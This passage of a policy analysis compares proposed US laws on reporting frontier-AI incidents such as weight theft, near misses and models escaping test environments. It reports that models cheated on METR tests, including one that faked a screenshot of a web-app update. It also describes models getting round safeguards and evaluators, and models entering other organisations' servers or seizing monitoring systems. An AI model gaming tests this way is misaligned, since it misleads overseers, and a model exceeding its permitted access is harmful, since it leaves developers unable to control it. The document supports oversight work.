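The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this provision. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state reporting laws too, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The Office of Rep. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, says a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head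 of federal affairs, also thinks common federal standards make sense for incident reporting, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would clearly improve reporting of stolen weights, because developers would have to report thefts that state laws don't currently require them to report. But the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If a cheaper training method let a small laboratory build a dangerous model with less computing power, neither the department nor any state could extend the reporting duty to that laboratory.

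### Theft without injury, and theft that nearly happened

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report stolen models even if the theft has harmed nobody. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify reporting before any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They compare such early reporting with the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The theft of a frontier model meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on what the model can do, which is a good reason to limit the reporting duty to the most capable models.

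The usual objection is that companies would have to report trivial lapses. That objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which covers any "unauthorized access" to weights and so might include an engineer who opens the wrong folder. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by covering only exfiltration and deliberate, malicious modification. Moran's bill includes attempted thefts, but only if the developer reasonably thinks the thief had "a credible prospect" of success. It also defines weights as something sufficient to reproduce or use the model, which would exclude the theft of a useless fragment. Combining Anthropic's narrower list of events with Moran's definition of weights would exclude most trivial cases without requiring injury.

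Near misses are harder to define. Moran's bill would require a report if an incident was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, a developer would have to report a near miss if a power cut disconnected an intruder who was copying a model. If the developer's own limit on outgoing data had stopped the copying, the near-miss rule would not apply, although the developer might still have to report an attempted theft.

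This is a sensible test, but it would miss cases where safeguards only just worked. An agent that defeats four barriers and fails at the fifth has revealed a serious problem. Developers could describe such cases in a periodic summary, like the summary of risks from internal model use that the FRONTIER Act would require every three months.

Few companies train frontier models, so a wide definition of reportable intrusions and thefts seems unlikely to overwhelm officials with reports, as critics of wide definitions fear it would. If ten developers each filed 100 reports a year, the total would be about a twentieth of the roughly 19,000 that CISA expects annually under CIRCIA.

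The danger is greater where a definition covers ordinary misbehaviour. Moran's bill includes any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or get round safeguards. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model asked to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. The bill excludes behaviour in tests only if the test was designed to elicit it and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in real use. A developer that runs thousands of tests could therefore have something to report every day. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because it does not define "loss of control". Both bills would work better if they required a report only when a model had reached something outside its permitted environment or had disabled a safeguard.

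### Unreleased models and misuse by customers

Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus much more on unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since it would require reports to include whether the incident involved internal use. But the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could argue that a model still in training does not qualify because nobody has used it yet. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "trained" to the definition.

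The duty to report should depend on what happens during a test, not on the kind of test. Developers would have to report a model that enters someone else's server, whatever the purpose of the test, but not a failure that stays inside a closed environment and affects nobody else. This would address a concern developers could raise, that research needs room for things to go wrong and a reporting duty might lead them to run fewer risky tests.

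None of the three proposals clearly requires a developer to report an attack by a customer. The clause on dangerous cyber capabilities in Moran's bill comes closest, but a report under it could describe what the model can do without naming any victims. The main objection to a broader duty is privacy, especially since innocent security researchers often make requests that look like an attacker's.

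A narrow reporting rule would answer much of this objection. It could require a developer to report only when it reasonably believes someone has used its model to break into another organisation's system, and to send the evidence of that intrusion instead of the customer's whole history. Some attackers would move to downloaded models, but developers were already banning attackers in 2025 and 2026, and many serious ones still used commercial services.

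### A short notice, then the full account

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that deadlines for reporting AI incidents already vary a good deal. No single deadline suits both an early warning and a full explanation, because engineers who are still trying to shut an intruder out cannot write a reliable account of how the intruder got in. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, the law should require only a simple notice at first. The full report could follow once the company has dealt with the incident, or when officials ask for it.

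The notice needs to give only the kind of event, when it happened, whether it is continuing, and whom to call. Someone can write that in half an hour, which largely answers the objection about cost. The notice might be wrong, so the company must be free to correct it. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend a report, and Moran's bill requires further reports as important facts emerge.

Arnold and Llerena would also let companies report many events periodically. METR has argued that regular reports save time and avoid the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch. Periodic reporting works much better for patterns of minor misbehaviour than for model theft, because even a monthly report could arrive after the thief had used the stolen copy.

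The full report should let an outsider judge how dangerous the event was. For a model that escapes a test, Arnold and Llerena's questions include:

- how hard the test environment was to escape;
- which instructions and incentives the developer gave the model;
- how the model's safeguards differed from those on public products;
- how much effort it took to stop the model;
- when and how the developer plans to resume testing.

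A report on a model's escape should show whether the model defeated its safeguards or used a security gap someone had left. For stolen weights, the report should add how the thief got in, how much data left the network, and whether the thief would need other stolen files to run the copy. Moran's bill covers some of this, including the suspected attacker, the method and any safeguard that failed. The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable details is only slightly longer than California's, but the act lets the Commerce Department add to it by regulation.

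A government collection of such reports would be an obvious target for spies. Developers could keep the most sensitive material, such as working attack code, on their own premises and let officials inspect it there. This would make it harder for analysts to compare cases, so the exception should be narrow. Ezell and colleagues argue in their work on incident analysis that the record of what the agent did is too useful to leave out.

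### Making it safe to look and to tell

A company that must report the risks and incidents it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by doing them badly or not at all. They recommend setting minimum requirements and allowing anonymous and aggregated reports. For incidents, the equivalent would be a basic standard for logging and monitoring, so that a company could not avoid reporting by turning off the systems that detect incidents.

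Legal protection for companies that report can also help, and Moran's bill offers a lot of it. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it or demand it through legal discovery. Reports would be exempt from public records laws, and filing one would not waive trade secret protection. Governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty.

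The bill largely prevents a developer from hiding evidence of its negligence by putting it in a report. It protects only the report and material created solely to prepare it, so a court could still obtain the company's ordinary logs. The ban on using reports to regulate companies is more troubling. If several reports revealed the same unsafe test environment, the Commerce Department would want to make the developers fix it. The bill allows agencies to use reports to prevent risks to public safety, but it is unclear when preventing a risk would count as regulating a company.

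The FRONTIER Act protects companies less. It limits access to officials with a specific need to know, but its reporting section does not stop them, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, from using a report in court. That could make companies' lawyers more cautious about what a report includes. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of an honest and timely report in civil lawsuits while still letting regulators require repairs.

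### Who should receive reports, and who should investigate

Both House bills send reports to the Commerce Department. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have sent them to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to receive them. An office that specialises in AI is well placed to understand an escaped model, but it can offer less help to a developer with a foreign intelligence service in its network, a problem with which CISA and the FBI have more experience.

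One report that reaches all three would be better than three separate reports. Moran's bill expressly lets Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and Anthropic's framework would add the national laboratories. But every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Moran's bill would also have Commerce inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or continuing danger. They may need to know that a model was stolen, but not how.

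The FRONTIER Act would also let any member of the public use its confidential reporting channel, which is useful because an engineer who thinks an employer has hidden a theft could report it there. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. The officials who run the channel should at least have to check reports from people with inside knowledge.

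Countries would also benefit from sharing reports, because the developer, its computers and the victim are often in different countries. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest using this route to inform American officials, and see Britain's AI Security Institute as another source of expertise. Developers might worry about their secrets spreading, so governments could share warnings and signs of attack widely but rarely share weights, designs or attack methods.

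In the United States, some state laws restrict what officials may share from developers' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because those assessments may contain the information most important to national security.

Somebody also has to check the company's account. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department demand records and testimony, but only to enforce the reporting duty, so the department could more easily find out whether a developer had hidden an escape than why the escape happened. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and suggest that outside auditors could gather the facts. METR and Redwood's study of the Hugging Face breach shows what outsiders can find, and their agreement with OpenAI shows why the company should not decide which questions they may ask.

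Full investigations are slow and expensive, and few people with the skills to do them are independent of the developers. An independent body modelled on those that investigate air accidents could start with the two or three worst incidents a year. It would need a legal right of access to logs, staff and the model, and it should publish its findings once the developer has fixed the flaw.

### A flowchart tried on ten incidents

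Most of these proposals rest on argument, but Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of criteria and applied them to documented cases. They assessed the laws as they stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Their criteria are for deciding when an incident needs an international response rather than when a company should file a report, but both decisions involve much the same difficulties.

The researchers drew up 27 candidate factors from AI laws, incident databases and reporting systems in other fields, and reduced them to eight criteria. They arranged these as a flowchart:

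1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Does the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a loss of developer control? If so, escalate it at once, even without harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe?
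6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The flowchart had three possible outcomes: "escalate" for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering help, and "discard". For each incident, the researchers asked whether the flowchart would have triggered escalation, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as how many countries the incident affected or what data the developer had, to see when the outcome would change. The paper gives one result for each incident and none for the individual variants.

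| Incident | Result | What decided it, or made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
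| Agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Nobody identified its operator or model |
| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| Violent conversations before a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread and lasting damage |
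| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread and lasting damage |

The flowchart worked best on sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, but even those took some interpretation. The researchers escalated the Claude espionage campaign immediately, although it is not obvious which of the three conditions in the third step describes a human-directed operation that involved no stolen weights.

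Harm that builds up gradually was harder to rate. Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have looked severe enough to escalate. Grouping the images helped, but neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any one category of the scale, so the researchers had to judge the combined harm themselves. They suggest using a method from banking, in which regulators would set a normal rate for this kind of harm and require a report when the rate rises abnormally. Developers would have to agree on categories and collect comparable data, which they have not done.

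The discarded cases are more informative about cyber incidents. The flowchart's first step removes an incident if nobody can show that AI was involved, and the victim in case B often cannot. The flowchart also discarded the school shooting because the model had not caused the attack, even though the developer may have had a useful warning. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with the attacker, and the company did not alert the authorities.

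The study tests ideas rather than measuring accuracy. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and it accepts that other assessors might have decided differently. None of the ten was a theft of weights, so the team did not test its rule on case A. The study also misstates California's rule on stolen weights by including property damage. The enacted text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires death or bodily injury. The error makes California's law look slightly broader than it is, so it does not weaken the criticism that the law requires a report only after harm has occurred.

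### A specimen definition

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. The legislature would choose the computing or capability thresholds.

A law could, for example, require a frontier developer to report an event if it reasonably believes that (a) a person without authority, or a model, has copied enough of a frontier model's weights to run that model; (b) a user has entered another organisation's computer system without permission, and one of the developer's models did a significant part of the work; or (c) one of the developer's models, without instruction, has entered another organisation's computer system without permission or has taken control of the developer's own security or monitoring systems. The developer would also have to report such an event if it was likely to happen and only luck prevented it. The duty would apply before and after a model's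 release, whether or not anyone suffers injury or loss. The developer would have to send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days, and promptly tell any affected organisation it can identify.

Paragraph (a) covers the theft in case A. The developer must report the theft within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the copying happened. The developer does not have to value the model, identify the thief or wait for someone to use the copy.

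Paragraph (b) applies to the developer in case B if its logs give it good reason to think the criminal got into the supplier's network. The developer must then tell both the supplier and the government. It might sometimes be wrong, but the supplier can check its own network and the developer can correct the notice. A criminal who used a model only to polish a ransom note would not trigger a report, because the model would not have done a significant part of the break-in. Cases between these two would be open to dispute, so a regulator would need to publish examples of what counts as "significant".

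Case C falls under paragraph (c) as soon as the developer realises that its model has entered another company's servers, even though the damage is small. The paragraph covers all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the computing threshold, because one of the models in Anthropic's accidental intrusions was not a frontier model.

This wording would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since anyone may use the website used to send it. It also would not cover the people who used Claude Mythos without permission, since they did not take its weights. Adding every harmful or unauthorised act would cover both, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary misbehaviour, most of which would fit better in a periodic summary.

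Suppose an engineer at the developer opens a folder of model weights that she has no permission to see, realises her mistake and closes it. She has copied nothing, and a theft was never likely, so the specimen requires no report. The FRONTIER Act might require one within 72 hours, because its definition includes any unauthorised access to the weights. If she had started copying the files to a personal drive and stopped only because the drive was full, the developer would have to report it as a near miss under the specimen.
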